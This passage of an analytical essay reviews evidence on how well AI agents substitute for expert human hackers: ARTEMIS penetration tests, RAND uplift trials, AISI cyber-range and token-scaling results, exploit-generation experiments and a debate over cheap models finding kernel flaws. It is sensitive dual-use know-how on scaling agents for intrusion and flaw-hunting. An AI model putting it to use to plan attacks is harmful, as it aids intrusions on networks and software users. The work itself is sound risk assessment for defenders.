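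The ten professionals made 69 valid reports, covering 49 different flaws. Two of the flaws were each reported by most of the professionals, but most of the others were found by only one or two people. Together, the group found almost four times as many flaws as its best member. The average professional found 6.9, so ten people found about seven times as many as an average one, which corresponds to a λ of 0.85. There might have been much more duplication on a smaller network.

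GPT-5 came 7th, 11th and 15th, depending on the software around it, and its best score was 2.7 times its worst. Two other agents found nothing because their models refused the task, although the same models did not refuse it inside ARTEMIS. An exchange rate measured for a model with one set of tools may therefore be wrong once someone builds better tools.

Lin and colleagues put the cost of a professional tester at about $60 an hour, slightly more than the pricier agent configuration and over three times as much as the cheaper one. But someone has to deal with the agents' false reports. Five of the cheaper configuration's 11 reports were invalid or duplicates, compared with two of the professionals' 71. An attacker who relied on such reports would waste time on flaws that didn't exist, and might alert the defenders while trying to exploit them.

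ARTEMIS was better than people at following up several leads at once. When it found a lead, it immediately started another agent to investigate it. One of the strongest professionals noted a promising server but never went back to it. ARTEMIS also got into an older machine that every professional had abandoned because their browsers couldn't load its page.

The best professionals were more likely to use a first success to get further into the network. ARTEMIS tended to report a flaw immediately and move on. On one system it reported some minor problems and missed a critical flaw that 80% of the professionals had found, partly because it couldn't operate the graphical interface.

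In a penetration test, a report earns points whether or not anyone builds on it, but in an intrusion like SolarWinds, most of the value comes from what the attackers do after gaining their first foothold. ARTEMIS's second place therefore shows that an agent can compete with professionals at searching a large network. It is much weaker evidence that agents can replace the experts who would carry out the rest of the attack, especially since that work is harder to divide among many agents.

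Lin and colleagues tested whether the missed flaws were beyond the agent by giving its cheaper configuration hints about four of them. It found each of the four at least once, though not at every level of hint. They infer that it could carry out the necessary steps but had trouble recognising where to look. If so, an expert who spent a few minutes directing the agents might help more than many additional agents would.

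### Results that lasted less than a year

RAND, the institute behind the five levels of attacker described earlier, ran a randomised trial of how much AI helps less skilled people to hack (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people took part, some of them novices and others with technical backgrounds. Half could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI. They attempted three attack chains, each a series of tasks covering an attack from start to finish.

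Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. The gains in completing whole chains were mostly too small to distinguish from chance, as were the differences in speed. The models also refused to answer some questions from half of their users.

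RAND then gave the same challenges, without the participants, to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands and write its own programs, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). It solved every challenge in less than an hour each, for under $20 in total. The human participants had been allowed eight hours. The agent's instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people intervened only when a process stopped responding.

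The models in the later study were newer, and they worked as agents, whereas participants in the earlier one had used models as chatbots and had to carry out the work themselves. RAND's comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two changes. The researchers also saw one model use progress that a different model had left on a target, which saved it time and money, so not every attempt started from scratch.

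Even with these reservations, the second study makes any fixed exchange rate difficult to use. With a chatbot from August 2025, novices needed an unknown and possibly infinite number of hours to complete the harder chains. By April 2026, a novice who could install Claude Code needed less than an hour. If an expert would take longer than that on any of the challenges, the agent's X for that challenge is already below 1, and counting agent hours as expert hours is no longer pessimistic.

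The 2023 report's assumption of ordinary skill was reasonable at the time. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, models in 2023 could do security tasks suited to an apprentice with less than a year of experience. In 2025, they began to complete tasks that typically require more than ten years of experience. An analyst who uses the 2023 report's formula now therefore can't assume that a capable general model is a regular-skill agent, even if nobody trained it specially for hacking.

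AI's effect on the gap between skilled and less skilled people is less certain. RAND's trial suggests that novices may gain more, but data from Hack The Box suggest the opposite. The company compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day contest. MSP Channel's *AI vs. human* reports output gains of up to 4.1 times for elite teams and 1.4 times across all teams, while IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports weaker outcomes for the less skilled. The comparison wasn't randomised, and Hack The Box sells security training, so it has an interest in concluding that training still matters.

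*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Many teams in the contests it examined planned to work alongside the AI but handed over entire tasks under pressure. This worked better for experts, who gave the AI more technical detail. Less experienced users tended to repeat their requests in the hope of a better answer. This "answer shopping", as the study calls it, resembles replacing skill with repeated attempts, and it had a low success rate. RAND's later result suggests that agents now need less expert guidance, at least on self-contained challenges.

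If AI helps experts most, it also changes how many hours they need. The 2023 report's figure of 10,000 hours is based on people who worked without modern AI. A team that produced 4.1 times as much per hour would need only about 2,400. Results from a contest may not carry over to a long intrusion, but defenders concerned about human attackers as well as autonomous agents can't rely on 10,000 hours as a minimum.

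### Why the tests may flatter agents

Most of these tests used tasks that somebody already knew how to solve. Contestants who know that an answer exists have a reason to keep going, and can tell when they have finished. *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by the AI security company Irregular, notes that such a clear goal keeps agents working after partial progress, whereas success in real testing is gradual and harder to recognise. This fits the behaviour of ARTEMIS, which had no known answer to look for and often stopped at a minor flaw.

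Known answers also remove much of the time that real attackers spend on dead ends. Dean guessed that a real task requires about five approaches, but none of the human tests measured the number. If experts recognise dead ends earlier, their advantage is greater in a real attack than on puzzles.

The targets were also passive. In RAND's challenges, no defender detected an attack or tried to stop it. In the ARTEMIS trial, the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions that they would normally have blocked. An agent could therefore retry after a mistake with almost no penalty, which removes most of the expert's advantage in the ten-step attack considered earlier.

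Correcting for known answers and passive targets would probably raise X, which would only loosen the bound. The small samples, however, could have distorted the results in either direction. METR's ratio comes from four repairs, and Lin and colleagues say they had too few participants for statistical tests.

Sperisen and colleagues argue that future evaluations should include defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They acknowledge that such tests are much more complex and expensive to set up, and that the results would depend on the defenders' skill. AI may also be making defenders better, which a test of attackers alone can't measure.

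## Experiments that give agents more attempts and more computing

An operator can give an AI agent a larger token budget or more attempts without changing the underlying model. Any improvement then comes from the extra tokens or attempts rather than from a more skilled model, so these experiments come close to testing the substitution directly. Many of the results come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tracked the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023.

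### A simulated network with 32 steps

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (March 2026) compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two cyber ranges. One is a corporate network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps, and the other is an industrial control system with a seven-step attack.

With 10 million tokens per attempt, the oldest model, GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 steps on the corporate range, while the newest, Opus 4.6, completed 9.8. Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator. The industrial range was much harder. The most recent models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of its seven steps, and no attempt got past the third.

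Progress was log-linear, meaning each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of steps. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps with 100 million tokens. Going from 10 million to 100 million takes about 3.3 doublings, so each doubling added a little under two steps. Doubling from 50 million tokens took five times as many additional tokens as doubling from 10 million, for about the same gain.

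Counting steps also overstates the agents' progress. In the best attempt in the March paper, the agent completed 22 of the 32 steps, but AISI estimated that those 22 would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole range. By that estimate, the expert would spend an average of about 16 minutes on each step the agent completed and 48 minutes on each of the ten it didn't.

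AISI's later posts estimate the human time for the same range at 20 hours, up from an earlier estimate of 14, and don't explain the change. The difference is small for this subject, but it would matter to a bound. If an analyst used 20 hours and the true figure was 14, the bound would hold only for agents that needed at least 1.4 hours to do an expert's hour of work.

The human time also allows a rough comparison between the cost of hiring an expert and the cost of using more tokens to make up for a lack of skill. If Opus 4.6 had kept improving at the same rate, its average would have reached 32 steps at about 38 billion tokens. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a price of roughly $85 for 100 million tokens on this range, so a single attempt would cost about $32,000. At the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues gave for a professional tester,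 an expert's 20 hours would cost $1,200. But AISI stopped at 100 million tokens, and an agent might get permanently stuck long before it had used 38 billion.

### A newer model or a bigger budget

Within a few months, newer models completed the corporate range without a larger budget. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed it in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports six of ten for a newer version and three of ten for GPT-5.5. (AISI first reported two of ten for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.) The newer Mythos Preview also completed the industrial range in three of ten attempts.

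A more recent joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), reports that the two most reliable models had completed the corporate range in six and seven of ten attempts.

| Model | Tokens per attempt | Average steps (of 32) | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
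| Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 million | 11 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 | 100 million | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Most capable US models, July 2026 | 100 million | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank these models precisely. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its long attempts, but a model with a 20% chance of success would also fail all ten about one time in nine. The averages, which include partial progress from every attempt, are better evidence that the later models are stronger.

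With ten times as many tokens, an older model roughly matched its immediate successor, as long as the successor's budget stayed small. AISI reports that GLM-5.2 got as far on the corporate range as Opus 4.5, which suggests that Opus 4.5 reached about step 11 with 100 million tokens. Opus 4.6, released three months later, reached 9.8 with 10 million.

Extra tokens don't make up for a large gap between models. If GPT-4o had also improved by 59% with its first tenfold increase in tokens, it would have gained one step. If it had then kept gaining one step per tenfold increase, it would have needed about 100 million times its token budget to match Opus 4.6 at 10 million tokens. AISI never gave GPT-4o more than 10 million tokens, and the model's gains might have been even smaller, since older models generally benefit less from extra tokens.

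In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimated more generally that a developer who uses a tenth as much computing to train a model needs about 25 times as much to run it at the same performance. This figure is an average across tasks. Larger models gained more from each token on long, difficult tasks, while smaller ones gained more on easy tasks. An attacker would therefore find it hardest to replace a strong model with extra computing on the parts of an attack that need the most skill.

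Some models stop improving as their token budget grows. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, examined scores at different token budgets on seven benchmarks, including AISI's corporate range and a set of 71 hacking puzzles. On the puzzles, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On the range, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million. Mythos Preview had levelled off near the top. Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off near the bottom, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. The March paper had reported no plateau, but the Sonnet 4.5 result suggests that log-linear progress can end well short of a completed attack.

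McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models scored higher on most benchmarks mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. On the hacking puzzles, newer models also needed fewer tokens. To avoid counting lucky successes, the researchers considered a task within a model's reach only if the model had solved it in at least two separate attempts.

In December 2026, AISI reported results from a harder range called Zero Energy, which has automated protection on its machines and no deliberately planted route through the network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all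 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it could finish. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

The newest model also succeeded at the lowest cost. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, compared with $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports a similar pattern on other tasks. GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, and its successful runs cost substantially less, although both models had the same price per token. An attacker who tried to save money by running the older model many times would probably have spent more, and might still have failed on Zero Energy.

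The Zero Energy result has important limits. A configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, and there was no security team to respond to them. The network was also small and lacked the cloud services that most companies use. All three models faced the same conditions, though, so those conditions don't explain why one generation failed every time and the next succeeded every time.

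### One long task or many short ones

The 2023 report's 10,000 hours could consist of 10,000 separate one-hour jobs, or a few very long ones that an agent must complete from start to finish. Whether the difference affects the number of tokens needed depends on how quickly token use grows with task length.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates this growth from 78 hacking puzzles and 211 of METR's software tasks. For each task, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens and compared it with the time a skilled human would need. The result was a power law:

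tokens ∝ (human hours)^a

The fitted exponent, a, was between roughly 0.7 and 1.0. If it is 1, doubling the length of a task doubles the tokens, so one 10,000-hour task needs as many tokens as 10,000 one-hour tasks. If it is 0.7, the single long task needs about a sixteenth as many. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) also found exponents mostly below 1 when it compared AI models with the fastest human solvers of mathematical problems. These fits give no reason to think that long tasks need more tokens per hour of task length than short ones.

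AISI's own illustration, however, seems to imply that token use grows faster than task length. In it, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. If each step is a thousandfold increase, token use grows as task length raised to an exponent of about 1.7 between a minute and an hour, and about 1.9 between an hour and a 40-hour week. The illustration could fit an exponent of 1 only if "thousands" means nearly a million.

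AISI's time horizons suggest a value in between. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert about two hours. With 50 million tokens, that task length rises to about 14 hours. The budget is 20 times as large and the tasks are seven times as long, so the budget grows roughly as task length to the power of 1.5.

| Exponent | Where it comes from | Tokens for one 10,000-hour task, compared with 10,000 one-hour tasks |
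|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Low end of AISI's fit | One-sixteenth |
| 1.0 | High end of AISI's fit | The same |
| 1.5 | 80% time horizons at two budgets | 100 times |
| 1.7 | AISI's illustration, from a minute to an hour | About 630 times |

The fit and the time horizons measure different things. The fit uses the cheapest success on each task, so it leaves out failed attempts and any task that no agent solved. A horizon at 80% reliability has to include attempts in which the agent runs into several dead ends first. An attacker who can discard failed attempts may care more about the cheapest success, but still has to pay for the failures.

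Within the range that AISI tested, splitting a long task into shorter ones appears to save tokens. At 80% reliability, a 14-hour task needs a budget of 50 million tokens, while seven two-hour tasks need 17.5 million in total. If the operator repeats failed tasks, the totals rise to about 62 million and 22 million, so the long task uses almost three times as many tokens. Beyond the tested range, the comparison is guesswork, because the longest hacking task in AISI's set takes an expert 12 hours.

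Errors probably matter more than tokens in a very long task. Suppose an attack consists of 10,000 one-hour jobs, and an agent does 99.9% of such jobs correctly. If the operator can check each job as it finishes, the agent has to repeat about ten of them. If a single mistake spoils the whole attack and nobody can detect it until the end, the agent succeeds about once in 22,000 tries. Ordinary agents could manage the first attack much more easily than the second, although both involve 10,000 hours of work.

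### Work that an agent can check

AISI found that extra computing helps most when agents can check their own work, for example by running a program or testing whether an exploit works. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions without such a check, models stopped improving within the usual computing budget.

McFadyen and colleagues tested how feedback affects models' performance on tasks outside hacking. They let models submit answers repeatedly and, in half of the attempts, told them whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, repeated answers raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and by 9.3 points without it. The feedback made less difference on software and mathematics tasks where models could already test their own answers.

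Exploit development suits this approach unusually well because an attacker can test an exploit in private as often as necessary. In January 2026, the security researcher Sean Heelan described such an experiment in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. He asked agents built on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to write exploits for a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code, in six scenarios with different goals and protections. He gave each agent ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 a run with Opus 4.5.

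The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four, mostly in less than an hour. The hardest scenario took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and 50 million tokens, which cost about $50. Heelan was running four agents at once, so he estimated the total cost of solving it at closer to $150. He found that with more tokens the agents kept solving harder scenarios, until his money ran out.

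Heelan concluded that the number of tokens an organisation can process may soon limit its hacking more than the number of hackers it employs. His argument resembles the 2023 report's, but he attached two conditions. An agent must be able to search for a solution without human help, and it must be able to check what it finds quickly and accurately. He added that a real search requires a model with enough basic ability to interpret results and decide what to try next. More tokens don't provide that ability, so his argument also depends on how capable the agents already are.

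Heelan's experiment supports the argument only for a fairly simple target. QuickJS has about a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines in Chrome or Firefox and is at most a tenth as complex. The agents also used known gaps in the protections rather than inventing new ways around them, although Heelan pointed out that human exploit developers usually do the same.

Heelan was less sure about the rest of an intrusion. Getting into a network, moving through it, staying there and stealing data all require an agent to act on the real target, where one mistake can reveal the operation. An agent can't rehearse the whole job in private and then use only the attempt that worked. He suggested watching for companies that successfully sell AI agents to run important computer systems, since these agents would also have to avoid irreversible mistakes. At the time, he knew of no company that had fully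 automated such work.

An analyst should apply the exchange rate differently to exploit development and to attacks inside a guarded network. In exploit development, extra attempts mostly cost money. Inside a guarded network, each extra attempt also gives the defender another chance to notice the agents, as in the ten-step attack considered earlier. AISI's original ranges had no penalty for setting off an alarm, so their results provide little evidence about the risk of detection.

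### Longer attempts, more attempts and teams

An operator with a fixed number of tokens can spend them on one long attempt or several shorter ones. On AISI's corporate range, no model completed the attack when limited to fewer than 30 million tokens per attempt. Someone with 300 million tokens could therefore have made ten attempts of 30 million tokens, each with some chance of success, or 100 attempts of 3 million tokens, which would probably all have failed.

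Very long attempts can also be wasteful. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. The study recommends measuring the cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed.

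On difficult tasks, the cost per success first fell as the budget grew, because more attempts lasted long enough to succeed. It later rose, because agents that had made a fatal mistake or chosen a hopeless approach kept using tokens. For example, if five attempts cost $10 each and produce one success, the cost per success is $50. If doubling the budget for each attempt produces two successes, the cost per success stays at $50, and any smaller improvement raises it. An attacker would do best to stop each attempt near the budget where the cost per success is lowest and start again.

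*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares long attempts with repeated ones more systematically, using four agent systems, four benchmarks and budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It rates solutions on the Elo scale from chess, which converts the odds of winning into points. If ten independent attempts compete with one, the best of the eleven is ten times as likely to be among the ten as to be the single attempt. Odds of ten to one correspond to 400 Elo points, so repeated attempts raise the rating by 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens.

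At smaller budgets, several agents improved faster than this by continuing a single attempt, presumably because they could learn from what they had already done. But at the largest budgets, every agent was gaining fewer than 400 points per tenfold increase when the results from all the benchmarks were combined. Past some point, then, an operator would gain more by starting a fresh attempt than by continuing the old one.

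*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) offers an explanation for the slowdown, based on experiments in which agents tried to improve other AI models. The agents used extra tokens mainly to refine and carry out the strategy they had started with, and rarely found a better one. On the hardest benchmark, about 14 million additional tokens led to one more correct answer, which could easily have been chance.

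An agent that starts again can choose a different plan, though perhaps not a very different one if every attempt uses the same model. McFadyen and colleagues found that separate attempts helped most on questions a model can answer without interacting with anything, and least on tasks such as software repair, where each action changes the situation the agent faces next. The comparison didn't include hacking, but an intrusion clearly belongs in the second group.

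A team of agents could do better than separate attempts if its members shared discoveries and divided the work. The trial by Lin and colleagues comes closest to testing this in hacking. GPT-5 scored 38% higher in ARTEMIS, which uses a team of agents, than in Codex, a general-purpose coding agent. But ARTEMIS was also designed for security work, so teamwork may account for only part of the difference. A proper comparison would give a team and a single agent the same tools, instructions and total number of tokens.

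Even if teamwork accounts for the whole 38% gain, that is modest beside the 90% difference between the best and the median professional in the same trial. Still, the gain suggests that analysts shouldn't assume coordination always slows the work down. Agents that divide a search well could get more done per token than agents working separately, and the exchange rate would then fall as the number of agents grew.

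### When the agent is faster than the expert

On some hacking tasks, agents are now much faster than human experts. Digital Today, a Korean news site, reports that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve a puzzle that AISI thought might take a human expert about 12 hours, or about 69 times as long.

We can't tell from a time like this how much of the advantage comes from skill and how much from speed. In the report's formula, X stands for skill and V for speed, and the time that one agent takes depends only on X/V. If GPT-5.5 works at five times human speed, as the report's main example assumes, its X on this puzzle is about 0.07, and if it works at 100 times human speed, its X is about 1.4. The split between skill and speed makes no difference to the defender. An estimate that sets V to 5 and X to 1 assumes that an agent is at most five times as fast as an expert, and this agent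 was almost 14 times as fast as that.

If an entire attack went as quickly, the worst case for the report's system of 100 agents would shrink from 2,000 hours (83 days) to 144 hours (six days). But one puzzle is too little evidence for such an estimate about a whole attack, particularly since nobody would expect an agent to be equally good at everything.

Other results show that the puzzle was not a complete exception. AISI's puzzles include six that it expects to take a human expert more than eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. An agent would use 2.5 million tokens in 9 to 32 minutes at the rates in Heelan's hardest scenario and the median GPT-6.2 Astra run. If Mythos Preview works at a similar pace, it was at least 15 times as fast as the experts on these tasks. However, AISI had timed only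 a few people on them, and other experts might be quicker.

An analyst can miss such results by testing agents with too small a budget. AISI found that one recent model's 80% time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to four hours when its budget increased from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. A defender who saw only the lower figure would underestimate what the same model could do for an attacker willing to pay more.

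The bound can be false even if agents aren't better than experts at every part of an attack. Suppose agents work at the speed the analyst assumed and need only a tenth of an expert's hours for 90% of the work. The overall exchange rate is then below 1 unless they need more than nine hours for each expert hour of the remaining 10%. Even if a hired expert had to do that 10%, the agents would take 900 hours and the expert 1,000, so an attack with a supposed minimum of 10,000 hours would take 1,900.

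## Experiments that set cheap models against a leading one

An operator can also try to replace a strong model with many runs of a weaker one. This became a public dispute in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations. Stanislav Fort responded in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, arguing that small, cheap models could already do much of the same analysis. He compared the search for flaws to detective work, in which "a thousand adequate detectives" can cover all the ground, while a single genius has to pick a few places and may pick the wrong ones. Fort is the founder of AISLE, a security company that finds and repairs software flaws with models from several developers. AISLE benefits commercially if customers believe that the system around a model matters more than the model.

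The dispute tests the 2023 report's substitution more directly than any other evidence, although the expert being replaced is an AI model and not a person. If twenty runs of a small model match one run of Mythos, we still don't know how many would match a human expert. The two sides also often discussed different tasks. Spotting a flaw, checking that it is real, building an exploit for it and carrying out a whole operation require different abilities, and cheap models are much better at some than at others.

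### Spotting a flaw in the right piece of code

Fort gave eight small or cheap models the relevant code for two of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. Each model received a single function, which is a short section of a program, and some explanation of its purpose. The models had no tools and answered in one go.

The first flaw was a common kind of memory error in FreeBSD. All eight models found it, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. The second was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and had gone unnoticed for 27 years. It is subtler because it requires several conditions that look harmless separately. Fort judged that only GPT-OSS-120b recovered the full reasoning and that Kimi K2 recovered part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had analysed the FreeBSD flaw well, classed the OpenBSD code as robust.

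Many cheap agents can therefore replace a leading model at recognising an ordinary flaw, as long as they are given the right code. The programmer antirez argued that they can't replace it for the subtler OpenBSD flaw, because repeated runs of a model eventually stop exploring new possibilities, and the model's intelligence then becomes the limit. After testing GPT-OSS-120b, he concluded that weak models guess at the separate parts of the flaw without understanding how they combine, and that somewhat stronger models guess less and so are less likely to report the flaw at all.

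This is the 2023 report's condition about capability leaps again, but if antirez meant that only Mythos can make the leap, he was wrong about where it occurs. In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, by Vidoc Security, which also sells security tools, Claude Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three of its runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it in all three. A lucky guess can also be useful to an attacker, since a correct report is worth the same whether or not the model understood the flaw, but somebody has to tell the correct guesses from the wrong ones.

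### Checking whether the flaw is real

After Fort published his results, a reader named Chase Brower gave one of the small models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function. The model still reported a flaw. Fort then repeated the test with several models, running each three times on both versions:

| Model | Found the flaw in the original code | Recognised the repaired code as safe |
|---|---|---|
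| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The six models raised a false alarm in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired code, and only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. A model that reports a flaw in everything would also have scored perfectly on the original code, so the perfect detection rate is much weaker evidence of skill than it seemed. A similar control for the OpenBSD flaw might have shown whether GPT-OSS-120b understood it or guessed, but Fort didn't report one.

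The problem extends beyond one function. *Beyond True or False* (2026) tested ten models on pairs of vulnerable and repaired code. Fewer than 30% of the responses contained correct reasoning about both versions.

False alarms matter most when a search is large. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of which contains a real flaw, and a cheap model wrongly reports a flaw in 20% of the sound ones. It will produce about 2,000 false reports (0.2 × 9,999) and, at best, one true one. An expert would still have to check the reports, and at half an hour each, that would take 1,000 hours, or a tenth of the 2023 report's workload. At the false-alarm rate in Fort's control, there would be more than 6,600 false reports.

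An operator could ask the models to check one another's reports. If each check were independent and let through 20% of the false reports, three checks would reduce 2,000 false reports to 16. But three of Fort's six models made the mistake in every run, so asking one of them again would not remove any false reports. Choosing a different model to do the checking is also difficult. Fort showed more than 25 models a short piece of code that looks vulnerable but isn't. GPT-OSS-20b got this right and GPT-OSS-120b got it wrong, the reverse of their results on the repaired function.

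The leading model, Mythos, may have the same problem. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that the false-alarm rate of Mythos's unfiltered output is unknown, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the published successes are representative. The comparison between cheap models and Mythos is incomplete without that figure.

### Who chose the code

The main objection to Fort's experiment was that he had already done the expert's work by choosing the function and supplying hints. On the OpenBSD flaw, for example, he told the models which unusual behaviour to consider. Fort acknowledged that his results were an upper bound on what these models would achieve in a fully autonomous search, but argued that a well-designed system would narrow the search in the same way.

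Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested the objection by giving five models the whole file containing each of two flaws and asking them to find the vulnerability. Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning tools, ran each model eight times per flaw. In those 80 runs, the models named the right function as their main finding only three times and never fully described either flaw. They did much better when given only the function, and GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 found the FreeBSD flaw in every run. Three of the five models were leading commercial ones, so cheap models were not the only ones that had difficulty searching a whole file.

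David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, found the same difficulty with six flaws linked to Mythos. They gave each model the right file and read-only tools, and made three attempts per flaw. GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of its 18 attempts, and Kimi K2 in none. Kimi K2 had recognised the FreeBSD flaw in all of Fort's runs, when it saw only the relevant function. (David and Gervais also report one success for "Claude Opus 4.7", but the identifier in their methods is that of Claude Opus 4, a much older model.)

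Kimi K2's 18 attempts cost only $3.50, however, compared with $60.87 for GPT-5.5, so an operator could have bought about 313 Kimi K2 attempts for what GPT-5.5 cost. Kimi K2 would then need a success rate of only 1.6% to match GPT-5.5's five successes. A model with that rate would fail 18 times in a row about three-quarters of the time, so the experiment can't rule out the substitution. But Kimi K2 submitted 21 suspected flaws in its 18 attempts. At that rate, 313 attempts would produce about 365 submissions, and the operator would have to find the five correct ones.

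Software can do some of the narrowing that Fort did by hand. Vidoc Security had each model divide a file into chunks and then started a separate agent on every chunk. The FreeBSD file had 42 chunks, and no person selected the one with the flaw. This weakens the objection that only an expert could have chosen the code. The method doesn't help with false alarms, because the agents also examine the 41 chunks that don't contain the flaw.

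### Scanning whole systems

Fort responded to his critics by scanning entire codebases. His *System Over Model* describes a simple program that sends each file to a small model. The model writes a briefing on the file, looks for flaws, and then reviews its findings several times while searching the rest of the code for evidence.

Fort first tried the program on the file with the known FreeBSD flaw, using six models and three runs each. The models detected the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and correctly ignored the repaired version in 17 of 18. A run on the repaired file counted as correct if it reported nothing related to this flaw, whatever else it reported. That makes one false alarm, compared with 12 in his earlier control, although the models and scoring differed slightly.

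The results are also much better than Semgrep's for the same file. Semgrep used a plain request, whereas Fort's program contained instructions written for common flaws of this type. Expert knowledge went into writing the program instead of choosing the code. An expert has to write the program only once, and thousands of agents can then use it on any number of targets, so the expert's work adds very little to the cost of each attack.

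Fort had written the program after the FreeBSD flaw became public, so searching for unknown flaws was a fairer test. He ran it on the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, which has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. The scan took ten hours. All the tests, including this scan and one of OpenBSD, cost less than $100 in total.

Hundreds of findings passed the program's own checks. Fort and his colleagues examined the 30 to 40 that it ranked highest, with help from coding assistants, and some were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the security team was investigating another that appeared to be 26 years old. Fort didn't say how many of the 30 to 40 were false or what the rest contained, so the false-alarm rate and the number of missed flaws are unknown. He also tried the program on flaws that AISLE had previously found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption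 library. It reliably detected only a handful, and there were some that no model found.

Even so, the scan shows how quickly cheap agents can read. At about a minute per file, it took roughly 580 agent hours. A person reading 1,000 lines an hour would need 7,500 hours, so each agent hour covered about 13 hours of human reading. The 2023 report's main example assumes that an agent is at most five times as fast as an expert. If reading code were a large part of an attack, that limit could be too low, even for very small models. An expert wouldn't read every line, though, and would understand more of what they read.

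In another reply to critics, Fort cited a tracker at the University of California, Berkeley, in which AISLE led Anthropic in four of eight categories, including the total number of publicly registered flaws. This is weak evidence for small models because AISLE's main system uses a range of models, some of them Anthropic's, and because Vidoc Security notes that Anthropic had disclosed less than 1% of the flaws it claimed to have found.

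### What many cheap runs find, and what they leave to check

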